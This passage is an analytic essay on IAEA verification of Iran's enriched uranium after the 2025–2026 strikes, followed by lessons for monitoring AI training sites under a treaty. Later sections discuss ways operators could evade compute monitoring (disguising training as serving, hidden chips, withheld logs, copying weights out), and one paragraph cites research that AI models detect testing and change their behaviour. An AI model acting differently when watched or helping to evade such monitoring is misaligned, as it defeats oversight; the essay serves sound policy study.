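The last column shows each quantity multiplied by the top of its enrichment range, so the true figures are somewhat lower. The 60 percent material made up about 5 percent of the uranium in UF6 but contained about 40 percent of the U-235. The 20 percent stock shrank because Iran was using it as feed at Fordow to make more 60 percent material.

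The longest period for which production was estimated began in late May at the main Natanz plant and involved the least sensitive material. Of the 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 percent, the IAEA had verified 432.9 kg. The other 8 kg is about a week's output at the previous month's rate, so Iran had probably made it too recently for inspectors to check.

A significant quantity is 25 kg of U-235, the amount in about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, so 440.9 kg is a little over ten significant quantities. A country that enriched this stock further to 90 percent would leave some U-235 in the waste and might end up with enough for nine bombs. The 20 percent stock held up to one and a half more significant quantities.

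### The strikes and the July 2025 law

The Israeli attacks lasted from 13 to 24 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA concluded from satellite images that the attacks had affected seven facilities containing nuclear material: three enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and four conversion and fuel plants at Isfahan. Inspectors stopped work, with Iran's agreement, when the attacks began. *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025), by a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, reports that the inspectors moved to a UN compound in Tehran and left the country after the strikes.

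On the first day of the attacks, Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, wrote to Grossi that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied the same day that Iran had to declare any transfer of nuclear material out of a safeguarded facility. Iran has never explained the measures. They may have included moving cylinders, in which case the last verified locations are out of date.

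On 2 July, President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA until Iran's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met. Rauf writes that Iran's reported conditions for full cooperation included a guarantee against further attacks, continued enrichment and no return of the old UN sanctions. Iranian officials said the law did not end inspections but let the council decide each request separately. Grossi answered that Iran could not suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

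On 30 July the IAEA reminded Iran that the agency's checks on the highly enriched uranium were overdue. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of such material within a month, because a country could quickly turn it into a weapon.

In August Iran proposed what it called a new arrangement, under which the IAEA would request each visit to an undamaged facility individually. For damaged facilities, Iran would send a report within a month after the two sides finalised the arrangement, and they would then negotiate access. Iran could have stopped the process at any stage. Grossi asked instead for special reports on the enriched uranium and updated design information for the bombed plants, with normal advance notice for visits elsewhere.

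Grossi and Araghchi signed a compromise agreement in Cairo on 9 September 2025. It covered all of Iran's declared facilities and nuclear material, as the IAEA had wanted. Iran promised a report on the bombed plants and their uranium "at the earliest possible time", but the agreement set no deadline. The two sides also agreed to review how inspectors would work at each facility, without changing the safeguards agreement.

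### Snapback and the end of the Cairo agreement

Britain, France and Germany had already started the snapback procedure on 28 August. Resolution 2231, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, had ended the Security Council's earlier sanctions resolutions in January 2016, once the IAEA confirmed Iran's first steps under the deal. But it also let a party to the deal notify the Council that another party was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Russia or China could normally veto new sanctions, but under this procedure the United States, Britain or France could veto any resolution to keep the old ones lifted.

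The Council adopted no such resolution, and the three European governments consider six earlier resolutions to have been back in force since 28 September. Russia and China argue that the Europeans had no right to use the procedure because they had broken their own commitments under the deal and skipped its dispute process. Iran agrees and calls any measure based on snapback "null and void".

The IAEA's board sided with the Europeans. On 20 November it asked Grossi to report on Iran's compliance with the six resolutions, which require Iran to suspend all enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water work. Inspectors therefore had more to verify, but Iran did not let them into the plants where they could have verified it.

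Inspections elsewhere had resumed slowly. The IAEA had given notice of 11 inspections in the two days after the Cairo signing, but Iran initially allowed only one, at the Tehran Research Reactor. After the agency complained in October, it carried out 10 inspections at Bushehr and at the atomic energy organisation's site in Tehran. By mid-November, inspectors had visited seven of the 13 undamaged facilities and none of the bombed ones.

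In its resolution of 20 November, the board also asked for details of the uranium stock, including its location, quantity, chemical form and enrichment level. Iran told Grossi the same day that the Cairo agreement was "no longer valid and shall henceforth be regarded as terminated". In *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Davenport (2025) describes the termination as a response to the resolution.

The cancellation had a limited effect on inspections. The IAEA reported that by late February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once since the strikes. The exception was a power plant in the early stages of construction, which held no nuclear material. Iran still gave no access to the bombed facilities, which had held nearly all of the 60 percent enriched uranium, and no report on them.

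### The 2026 war and the interim deal

Grossi advised on verification at indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. Technical discussions were due to start in Vienna the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped all inspections.

The new attacks made the enrichment halls harder to reach. The IAEA reported that satellite images on 3 March showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main Natanz plant. Later strikes severely damaged the heavy-water plant near Arak and hit a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. Inspectors returned to Bushehr from 1 to 3 June but visited no other sites.

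On 10 June the board voted 21 to three, with ten abstentions, to demand complete information on Iran's nuclear material and all the access needed to check it. In its resolution, published by the IAEA, the board noted that the agency had been unable, in its annual safeguards report for 2025, to draw a conclusion about the unverified material.

A week later, the United States and Iran agreed on an interim memorandum to end the war, and US officials told reporters that it required Iran at minimum to dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The two governments gave themselves 60 days to settle the wider questions about the nuclear programme and sanctions.

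Disagreement over inspections began almost at once. On 23 June Iran's foreign ministry said that the IAEA would not inspect the bombed sites (Al-Monitor, *Iran says won't allow UN inspectors at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Grossi replied the next day that the memorandum explicitly provided for IAEA supervision and that inspections were "going to happen" (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, *IAEA chief confirms inspections of Iran nuclear sites*, 2026). Tehran's position was that inspections could take place only after a final deal, according to the headline of AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026).

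No such visits followed. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, told the board in September that the United States had broken the memorandum after three weeks and resumed its attacks. The four Western governments said that the agency had not entered any declared facility since June (Farrey, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). In its 1 September report, the agency repeated its estimate for June 2025 and said it could not establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026).

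On 9 September the board reported Iran to the Security Council. The IAEA's statute had required this since the board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, but members had delayed to give Iran more time, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) notes that the referral imposed no sanctions by itself.

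Inspectors had visited Bushehr again by November but had made no progress in accounting for the enriched uranium. On 19 November the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy reported. The head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that month that Iran would not send its enriched uranium abroad under any deal with Washington, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. If Iran holds to that, inspectors will have to verify the stock inside Iran, whether or not Iran dilutes it.

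### What satellite images can show at Isfahan

The IAEA had no inspectors at the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20 and 60 percent, so it had to rely on commercial satellite images and other open sources. On 6 February 2026 it told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance, and asked for a visit to check the design and the uranium inside. Iran refused, saying that the tunnels had been attacked.

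Overhead images can show a collapsed roof, a blocked entrance, freshly moved earth or a line of trucks, but not what is under a mountain or inside a truck. Rauf writes that highly enriched uranium is typically stored in cylinders about 1 metre long and 12 centimetres across. The sharpest commercial images have pixels about 30 centimetres wide, so even a cylinder lying in the open would be a few pixels long and less than one pixel wide.

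The traffic at Isfahan could therefore have come from workers removing cylinders, clearing rubble or strengthening the entrance against another attack. The IAEA also observed activity at Natanz and Fordow and wrote that it could not confirm the purpose without access. Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) described the activity as regular and unexplained.

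Images are more useful when nothing has changed. If frequent pictures show that every known entrance has stayed buried under the same earth, the cylinders inside have probably not left. That inference fails if there is an unknown entrance. It also doesn't cover anything Iran removed before the entrances were blocked, and Iran had announced its "special measures" on the first day of the attacks.

Grossi told Russian state media in July 2026 that the IAEA believed the stock was still at Iran's nuclear facilities (Sputnik, *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, 2026). This judgement is reasonable but much less certain than what the agency knew before the strikes. A truck could carry the whole 60 percent stock, which Rauf estimates would fit in as few as 16 cylinders.

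Analysts have named other places where Iran might keep the enriched uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* called for close attention to Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, and to an older complex from 2007 that may have stored enriched uranium. These suspicions are based on construction work, and no published evidence shows that cylinders went to either place.

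Images are also poor evidence about whether Iran is enriching uranium. Yamaguchi and Gambrell reported in June 2026 that Iran and the IAEA both said no enrichment was taking place. In its written report that month, the agency more cautiously wrote that it could not verify whether enrichment had stopped. Large-scale enrichment at the known plants is unlikely because they were badly damaged, but a small underground plant would be much harder to rule out.

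### The plant that inspectors never visited

Just before the attacks, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. It wrote that it "intends to establish" the facility and that design information was ready for inspectors to examine there. The IAEA cancelled its visit, and seventeen months later it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether the plant contained nuclear material.

Iran's wording leaves it unclear how much of the plant existed. "Intends to establish" suggests an early stage, but design information that inspectors could check on site suggests Iran had at least prepared the rooms. An earlier declaration under modified Code 3.1, which Iran stopped applying in 2021, would have shown how much had been built.

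Most outside accounts place the plant inside the tunnel complex. Diplomats told Reuters they believed it was there, and the Institute for Science and International Security reached the same conclusion, but a senior diplomat told Reuters that its location remained unknown. In February 2026 Iran said the plant had been attacked. The IAEA could not check this against satellite images because it did not know where to look, and offered instead to examine the design information at the atomic energy organisation's headquarters in Tehran. Safety alone does not easily explain why Iran did not take up the offer, since nobody would have had to visit a bombed site.

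The plant matters because the 60 percent uranium needs little further enrichment. A single cascade of about 170 IR-6 centrifuges, with the output FDD estimates, could in theory turn about 49 kg of it into one bomb's worth of 90 percent uranium in about three weeks, if the waste still contained 20 percent U-235. A real cascade would probably take longer, and Iran would still have to make a weapon from the product. But one cascade fits in a small hall, and the IAEA does not know how many centrifuges Iran has outside the bombed plants.

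By November 2026 the agency was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to its report, quoted by Reuters. It had no evidence that the plant was running, but was concerned because it could not rule this out at a site Iran itself had declared.

### How inspectors would verify the stock again

Rauf notes that the IAEA holds records from late May and early June 2025 with a count of tagged uranium cylinders, sorted by quantity and enrichment level. These records are a good starting point because inspectors can use them to identify any surviving cylinder and measure it again.

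The work would go roughly as follows:

1. Iran sends a special report, which the safeguards agreement requires "without delay" after an incident that may have caused a loss of nuclear material. For each cylinder it would need to give the tag number, the contents, the position before the attacks and the position now. It would also have to estimate what the bombing destroyed.
2. Specialists make the sites safe to enter. Rauf lists unexploded bombs and the chemical and radiation hazards of scattered uranium. UF6 reacts with moist air to form hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic gas.
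3. Iranian workers recover the cylinders with IAEA staff present, and inspectors compare each tag with their records.
4. Inspectors weigh the cylinders and measure the enrichment level through the wall, using the same gamma rays as the monitor at Natanz. They also send samples to a laboratory.
5. Teams collect uranium from broken cylinders, pipes and rubble, sort it by enrichment level and measure it.
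6. The IAEA compares the total with its estimate for 13 June 2025 and asks Iran to explain the difference.

Rauf recommends that IAEA safety and security teams help Iran with the recovery rather than wait until the work is finished. This would let inspectors see where each recovered piece came from. If Iranian workers cleared a hall alone and presented contaminated scrap afterward, inspectors could not tell whether it had come from that hall.

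Inspectors would have to weigh and sample the uranium before any of it was diluted. Diluting 440.9 kg from 60 to 3.67 percent with natural uranium would produce about 8.8 tonnes of material. Inspectors could still calculate the total U-235, because dilution does not destroy it. But they could no longer match the contents to particular cylinders, so they would find it harder to discover that a cylinder had been only half full.

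Former officials told RFE/RL that verifying the stock would be a "heavy slog" and that the extent of inspectors' access would be crucial (Furlong, *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*). If most of the cylinders are intact and within reach, weighing them could be fairly quick, and most of the time would be spent digging out the tunnels and halls.

### Why some uranium would remain unexplained

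The balance that inspectors would try to close is:

unexplained difference = estimated stock − intact cylinders − uranium recovered from damage − estimated losses

Suppose the uranium enriched to 60 percent was in 16 equal cylinders, each holding about 27.6 kg, and three of them burst. The stock in the table is the IAEA's estimate, and the other figures are invented.

| Item | Uranium (kg) | Uncertainty (kg) |
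|---|---|---|
| Estimated stock on 13 June 2025 | 440.9 | 1.5 |
| 13 intact cylinders | 358.2 | 0.5 |
| Solid material left in three burst cylinders | 40.0 | 2.0 |
| Uranium in soil and rubble, estimated from samples | 24.0 | 8.0 |
| Unexplained difference | 18.7 | 8.4 |

The uncertainties combine to 8.4 kg rather than 12 kg because independent errors partly cancel. Nearly all of the combined uncertainty comes from the soil and rubble. Inspectors can weigh a cylinder to within a fraction of a percent, but they can only sample a few hundred tonnes of broken concrete and estimate the rest.

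An unexplained 18.7 kg would contain about 11 kg of U-235, a little under half a significant quantity. The shortfall is more than twice the combined uncertainty, so measurement error probably could not explain all of it. Some of the uranium may have drifted away as dust or be lying where nobody took a sample. Iran could also have emptied most of one cylinder before the attacks and attributed the loss to the bombing. Inspectors could look for the torn steel and uranium compounds that a burst cylinder leaves around it, but these would not show how full the cylinder had been.

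A collapsed tunnel would be a greater problem. If Iran reported that five cylinders were under rock that nobody could safely remove, the IAEA would have only Iran's word for the location of about 138 kg of uranium, or more than three significant quantities. Cameras installed by the IAEA could detect later digging but could not show that the cylinders had ever been there.

The starting figure is a smaller source of uncertainty. Inspectors had not verified 8 kg of the 60 percent stock, and some gas was still in the cascades when the bombs fell. Most of the gas in the centrifuges at Natanz would have escaped or reacted with whatever it touched. For low-enriched uranium, the starting figure could be off by many kilograms, but this matters less because 100 kg at 5 percent contains only 5 kg of U-235.

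Rauf thinks doubts about Iran's accounts might persist even with full cooperation, though he points out that the IAEA has managed difficult cases before. Governments would then have to decide how large an unexplained difference they could accept. A ten-kilogram discrepancy with a plausible cause would be much less worrying than two missing cylinders, which together could hold more than a significant quantity. Delay makes the decision harder, because weather and clearance work destroy evidence of where the uranium went.

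### Iran's argument that inspection is impossible

In September 2025 Iran justified keeping inspectors out by arguing that the safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime. In February 2026 it wrote that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspection "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that removing the threats would create the conditions for further cooperation.

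That September, Najafi developed the argument by citing two rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. They allow a state to suspend an obligation when unforeseen events make it impossible to carry out or radically change the circumstances. He said Iran had not suspended its safeguards duties but was "simply unable to perform them". He also blamed the attackers for the loss of continuity of knowledge.

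Grossi had replied to the earlier version on 3 February, writing that Iran could not make its duty to cooperate conditional on the removal of perceived threats. He said the agency was ready to discuss special procedures for the bombed plants at once, but Iran had not responded. In September the four Western governments accepted that safety concerns had affected inspections, but saw no remaining technical obstacle.

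Iran's argument is strong for the periods when it was being bombed. Its fear of further attacks was also well founded, since the war of 2026 began two days after a round of negotiations. A list of cylinder locations would help anyone planning another strike, and the United States sits on the IAEA's board. Iran could reasonably ask for tight limits on who may read it.

The impossibility argument is much weaker for the eight months between the two campaigns. Inspectors were then visiting other Iranian facilities, including some in Isfahan, so they could work in the country. Iran could also have written the missing report without letting anyone into a damaged building. Under the treaty rule that Najafi cited, a temporary impossibility excuses a state only from what it cannot do, and only while the impossibility lasts.

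## What the Iranian case suggests for monitoring AI training sites

Researchers who study how governments might limit advanced AI often use nuclear inspection as a template. Most of their proposals concern training, in which a developer runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to produce a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If two rival governments agreed to limit large training runs, or to declare them in advance, each would want to know what was happening in the other's data centres. The Iranian record shows what happened to a similar monitoring system over ten years.

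### What researchers have proposed

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system with three parts. Software on each chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights in the chip's memory for inspectors to collect later. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to prove how they had produced those weights. Governments would monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock of chips.

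A month later, Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, was cautiously optimistic that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had already managed. The preparation would include finding affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and starting with a limited system that governments could strengthen later.

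*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. The three technical ones are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The other three, which rely on people, are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress on them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections can often replace technology that isn't ready.

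Persistent monitoring of a data centre would combine four kinds of record:

| Record | What inspectors would learn | What they would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Which chips are on the site | What the chips are doing |
| Power use | How hard the chips are working, and when | Which program they are running |
| Network traffic | How much data moves between chips and off the site | The content, if it is encrypted |
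| Signed workload logs | Which programs ran, and for how long | Any work on chips that keep no log |

A signed log carries a cryptographic code that reveals later changes, like the IAEA's authenticated camera images.

### How AI researchers have used the Iranian case

An appendix to Baker's paper describes most of the 2015 deal's monitoring as standard methods that inspectors used more often or in more kinds of places. It identifies the procurement channel as the only new mechanism. Baker also notes that the parties abandoned the deal after complying with it for years.

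Baker is optimistic partly because ordinary safeguards combined with the Additional Protocol had no known major failures. That record excludes what Iran did after it stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, which Baker considers outside the scope of a technical assessment. The exclusion is fair for judging whether inspectors can detect cheating while they have access. But monitoring in Iran broke down mainly because Iran withdrew its consent, which a technical assessment does not cover.

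*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the IAEA's system a "vital role model" and cites the discovery of Iran's secret enrichment facilities in the early 2000s. The discovery is a poor example because foreign intelligence found Natanz first, and Baker lists Iran among the countries whose secret sites ordinary safeguards missed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) comes closer to the main problem in noting that the US withdrawal undermined the deal.

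Where the comparisons below name no source, they are inferences from the Iranian record and not claims from the AI literature.

### Enrichment monitors and workload measurement

The nearest counterpart to the monitor on the pipes at Natanz is a sensor on a chip's power supply. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, during training, serving (answering users' requests) and work unrelated to AI. In some recordings, the chip was training when the operator would have declared that it was serving. Training repeats the same steps many times, so its current tends to have a regular rhythm, while the current during serving varies with demand.

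Both instruments measure a physical by-product from outside, so the operator can keep the process itself secret. Both also need trustworthy calibration. At Natanz, inspectors could compare the monitor's readings with laboratory analysis of samples. In a data centre, they could run a known program on the same chips, or repeat part of a declared training run on a small secure cluster and check that the results match.

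The operator of an AI training site has more control over what a monitor measures than the operator of an enrichment plant does. Nobody can change how many gamma rays U-235 emits, but an AI operator writes the software that determines a chip's power use and could make training resemble serving a model to users. The difference between permitted and forbidden work may also be small, whereas the Natanz monitor could tolerate errors of several percent because highly enriched uranium would have produced a reading far above the deal's limit.

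Those errors would matter more at a large data centre. The amount of computation at a site is roughly:

C = N × r × u × t

The number of operations a site performs is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's maximum speed, the fraction of that speed it achieves, and the running time. A site with 100,000 chips, each with a maximum speed of 10^15 operations per second, would perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations if it ran them at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days. If inspectors can measure this total to within 5 percent, the uncertainty is about 1.6 × 10^25 operations. If a treaty required states to declare runs above 10^25 operations, that uncertainty could hide an entire undeclared run, a problem inspectors also had with uranium ore.

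Using 20 separate meters, each covering 5,000 chips with an independent error of 5 percent, would reduce the combined uncertainty to about 3.5 × 10^24. The improvement disappears if every meter has the same error, which is quite likely when all the chips are of one type and run the same software.

### Rotors and chips

Chips are easier to track than rotors in one important way. Baker points out that only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, whereas uranium and the equipment to process it come from many places. A foreign chipmaker's sales records would also let inspectors put an upper limit on a country's stock of chips, which they could not do for Iran's centrifuges after February 2021. But if a country made advanced chips in its own factories, as Iran made its own centrifuges, inspectors would need continuous access to those factories.

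An incomplete starting inventory would be a problem for monitoring chips, as it would have been for monitoring Iran's centrifuge rotors. If a country has a million advanced chips when monitoring begins and leaves 1 percent out of its declaration, it has 10,000 unmonitored chips. At the speeds in the earlier example, these could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in 29 days. Later counts would still match the declaration, as they would have if Iran had hidden rotors in January 2016.

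Operators of AI training sites could also report false failures. If an operator reported that 5 percent of the chips at a 100,000-chip site failed each year, it would replace 5,000 chips a year and could send any that still worked to another site. The deal's rule that inspectors confirm each failure before a replacement would work for chips too, though inspectors would have many more items to check.

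A hidden enrichment plant needed uranium as well as centrifuges, so inspectors had two chances to notice a diversion. Hidden chips need only data and electricity. A foreign intelligence agency could look for the power supply, since 10,000 chips might need about 14 megawatts including cooling, but many legal businesses use that much. An operator could also rent time on chips in several countries without moving any of them, which has no equivalent for centrifuges.

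### Import approvals and chip exports

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sorts the checks on exported chips by whether they establish where the chips are, who has them or what they are for. In one method, an auditor directs a live video walkthrough of a data centre. The paper presents export controls as a chance to test methods that a wider AI agreement could use later.

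In the procurement channel for Iran's imports, a false certificate of use could have kept an application away from the IAEA, which shows why all three questions matter. An AI agreement could avoid this by referring every large chip sale to the inspectors, whatever the buyer's stated purpose.

Checks on how chips are used would have to continue after delivery, because a data centre can switch from weather forecasting to AI training in minutes, whereas a manufacturer cannot easily turn a finished gas cylinder back into fibre for a centrifuge rotor. The procurement channel handled only a few sales a year and took weeks to review each one, a pace that would not suit the chip trade. A workable system would probably approve trusted buyers in advance and concentrate on where the chips went.

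The procurement channel also gave Iran a vote on its own imports in return for accepting the rules. A country under another government's export controls has no such vote, so it has less reason to accept the rules or admit auditors.

### Bans on kinds of research

Governments might want to ban some kinds of AI research, just as Section T of the nuclear deal banned weapons design. Section T left open who would check the ban and how, and two years later the parties were still arguing about both. An AI agreement could settle these questions before it took effect.

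Experiments that need thousands of chips would be easier to detect than a weapon simulation on an ordinary computer, but smaller experiments would not. Baker, Kulp and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller work. A researcher could test a forbidden method on a few chips and remember the result. For such cases, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies look more promising than sensors, since a foreign intelligence service found Iran's archive of weapons research.

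A ban on research would also need a definition that stayed useful as methods changed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn that even perfect verification of a technical rule does not show that the rule reduces the danger.

### Withheld logs and copied models

From February 2021 the IAEA's cameras kept recording in Iran, but Iran would not release the images. An AI agreement that left the logs at the data centre would let the operator withhold them in the same way. The site could send inspectors a daily cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the log that would change if anyone altered a single entry. Inspectors who later received the log could use the hash to confirm that it was the original, which the IAEA expected to have trouble doing with Iran's recordings. But the hash would not stop the operator from withholding or deleting the log.

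*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture all traffic entering and leaving a group of AI chips so that it could be verified later. This would make it harder for an operator to leave something out of the record. Inspectors would still need the operator's cooperation to compare the record with what the chips had done. Keeping an encrypted copy in a third country would prevent deletion, but the owner might fear that a rival would one day break the encryption.

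A gap in the record could do more harm at an AI training site than it did in Iran, because a model's weights can be copied. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. An operator could send a copy elsewhere in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. By contrast, when Iran had the cameras removed in June 2022, Grossi said the loss would become irreparable in three to four weeks.

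The harm from a gap in monitoring depends on when it happens. If monitoring fails for five days during a 90-day training run, inspectors should still be able to detect the run from the other 85 days. After training has finished, a half-hour gap may be enough to lose control of the model, because someone could send its weights out over the network. Limiting the outgoing connection to 10 megabits per second would stretch that transfer to about 18 days, giving inspectors time to notice it. Someone could still carry the weights out on a portable drive, so the site would also need searches at the door.

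Inspectors could recover from a gap in the uranium record by finding and weighing all of Iran's 60 percent stock. If they found a copied AI model, they still would not know how many other copies existed. Swipe samples can also reveal uranium work years after it has stopped, and Baker sees no obvious AI counterpart. Copied weights need chips to run on, and large-scale use takes thousands of them, so tracking chips would limit the damage without undoing it.

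### Who can switch the monitoring off

Iran could end the deal's monitoring without giving up anything it was building, because the centrifuges ran just as well without cameras. But a manufacturer could, in principle, design AI chips to stop working unless inspectors regularly renewed a digital licence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues urge caution about tools that both monitor and enforce, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement.

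A major power would be unlikely to let a rival share control of a switch for its data centres, especially if its armed forces used them. According to Baker, the 1991 START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons let either side suspend nearly all of the verification while it dispersed its forces in a crisis. An AI treaty would probably need a similar exception, so its drafters should plan for interruptions in monitoring.

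The more realistic aim is to ensure that a party loses something by switching off monitoring. By February 2021 Iran had little left to lose, because US sanctions were already back, and the other parties did not complete their main penalty, the snapback of UN sanctions, until September 2025. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) proposes graduated responses for AI, such as more inspections or the suspension of access to each other's markets. Smaller penalties are easier to impose quickly, but they work only while both sides receive the promised benefits. An AI agreement could fail as the Iran deal did if the more powerful party left first.

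Baker's advice to start with a limited, flexible system also has a drawback. The IAEA could adopt some new techniques by majority vote much faster than it could introduce measures that each country had to ratify. But in Iran, the measures with the weakest legal basis were the easiest to drop.

### Sending data off the site

If monitoring data leaves a site immediately, other governments learn of an interruption at once and keep everything recorded before it. Under the nuclear deal, the data went to a room at each Iranian site, so Iran could cut off inspectors' access to it. That arrangement was one of the concessions that secured Iran's consent. Baker lists cameras without live transmission among the precautions that made earlier nuclear inspections acceptable to states.

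AI developers have even more to protect. Daley argues that a rival could use apparently harmless data to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips. It could also store the data to analyse later with better AI. He therefore wants monitoring to separate evidence of compliance from all other information, and to let the inspected side check what inspectors have collected. For example, a site might report every hour only whether its work was within the agreed limit. This would reveal much less than its power readings, although inspectors would depend on the device that produced the report.

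Daley describes how fear of spying can lead a government to restrict access, which increases doubt about its compliance. The other side then demands more access, and the fear grows. Similarly, Iran stayed silent about its enriched uranium after the strikes, partly because it feared another attack, and its silence increased suspicion.

The strikes also weaken Baker's argument that governments would accept disclosing the locations of data centres because nearly all of them had disclosed their nuclear sites. The argument was reasonable in 2023, but Israel and the United States have since bombed sites that Iran had declared and the IAEA had inspected. Large data centres are hard to hide anyway, so a list of addresses may add little to what a rival knows. Details of their power supply and layout would be more sensitive.

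### Access by consent at Anthropic

AI companies already give some outsiders access voluntarily. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, and gives information about computing and training as examples of what is commercially sensitive. Treaty inspectors would need much the same information.

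The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made these cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed evidence. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

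METR was better placed than the IAEA had been with Iran's recordings, because it could examine the evidence before reaching a conclusion. It could also disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

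Readers have to trust METR's judgement, however. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot test which is right. That may be acceptable for a voluntary review, but a rival government would be unlikely to rely on it when deciding whether to limit its own AI programme. The right to disclose that evidence was removed is still worth copying. The IAEA did something similar when it published the date it had last verified each of Iran's commitments, so that governments could judge how much weight to give its other findings.

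Attackers can also target evaluators. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An organisation with access to several countries' data centres would attract far more capable attackers, so governments would have good reason to ask about its security before letting it in.

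### The case against the analogy

Some researchers doubt that nuclear inspection is a useful model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that nobody has a comparable way to detect harmful AI behaviour before it happens. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies seldom make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute.

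These objections are convincing if inspectors want to know whether a model is dangerous, but weaker if they only want to know whether a site has trained a model above a declared size, since chips and electricity are physical and measurable. Size is an unreliable guide to danger, however, because better training methods keep increasing what a developer can do with the same number of operations, whereas uranium enriched to 90 percent is as useful in a bomb now as it was in 1945. A fixed limit would gradually allow more dangerous models, so governments would have to keep renegotiating it.

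*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) raises a problem that nuclear inspectors never had. Iran's operators could mislead an inspector, but they did not have centrifuges that could do so on their own. Recent AI models can detect that someone is testing them and change their behaviour, and even full access to the weights and training logs does not solve this.

The parties' motives may differ too. Daley notes that some arms control agreements rest partly on both sides accepting that neither can win. If a government believes that a small lead in AI could become permanent, it has little reason to warn its rival about its progress, even with better monitoring instruments.

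Time is another difficulty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that states took thirteen years after founding the IAEA to settle on its model inspection agreement. AI could change beyond recognition in far less time. This is a reason to test the equipment now, before governments have agreed on any limits. Daley notes that scientists did so for the nuclear test ban, although their work took two decades.

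The Iranian case is useful mainly as a guide to the terms of access, because those depend on governments and companies with secrets to protect. Iran's monitors worked well enough to confirm a breach within a day in July 2019, and better sensors would not have kept them running after February 2021. The case is a poor guide to which instruments would work in a data centre.
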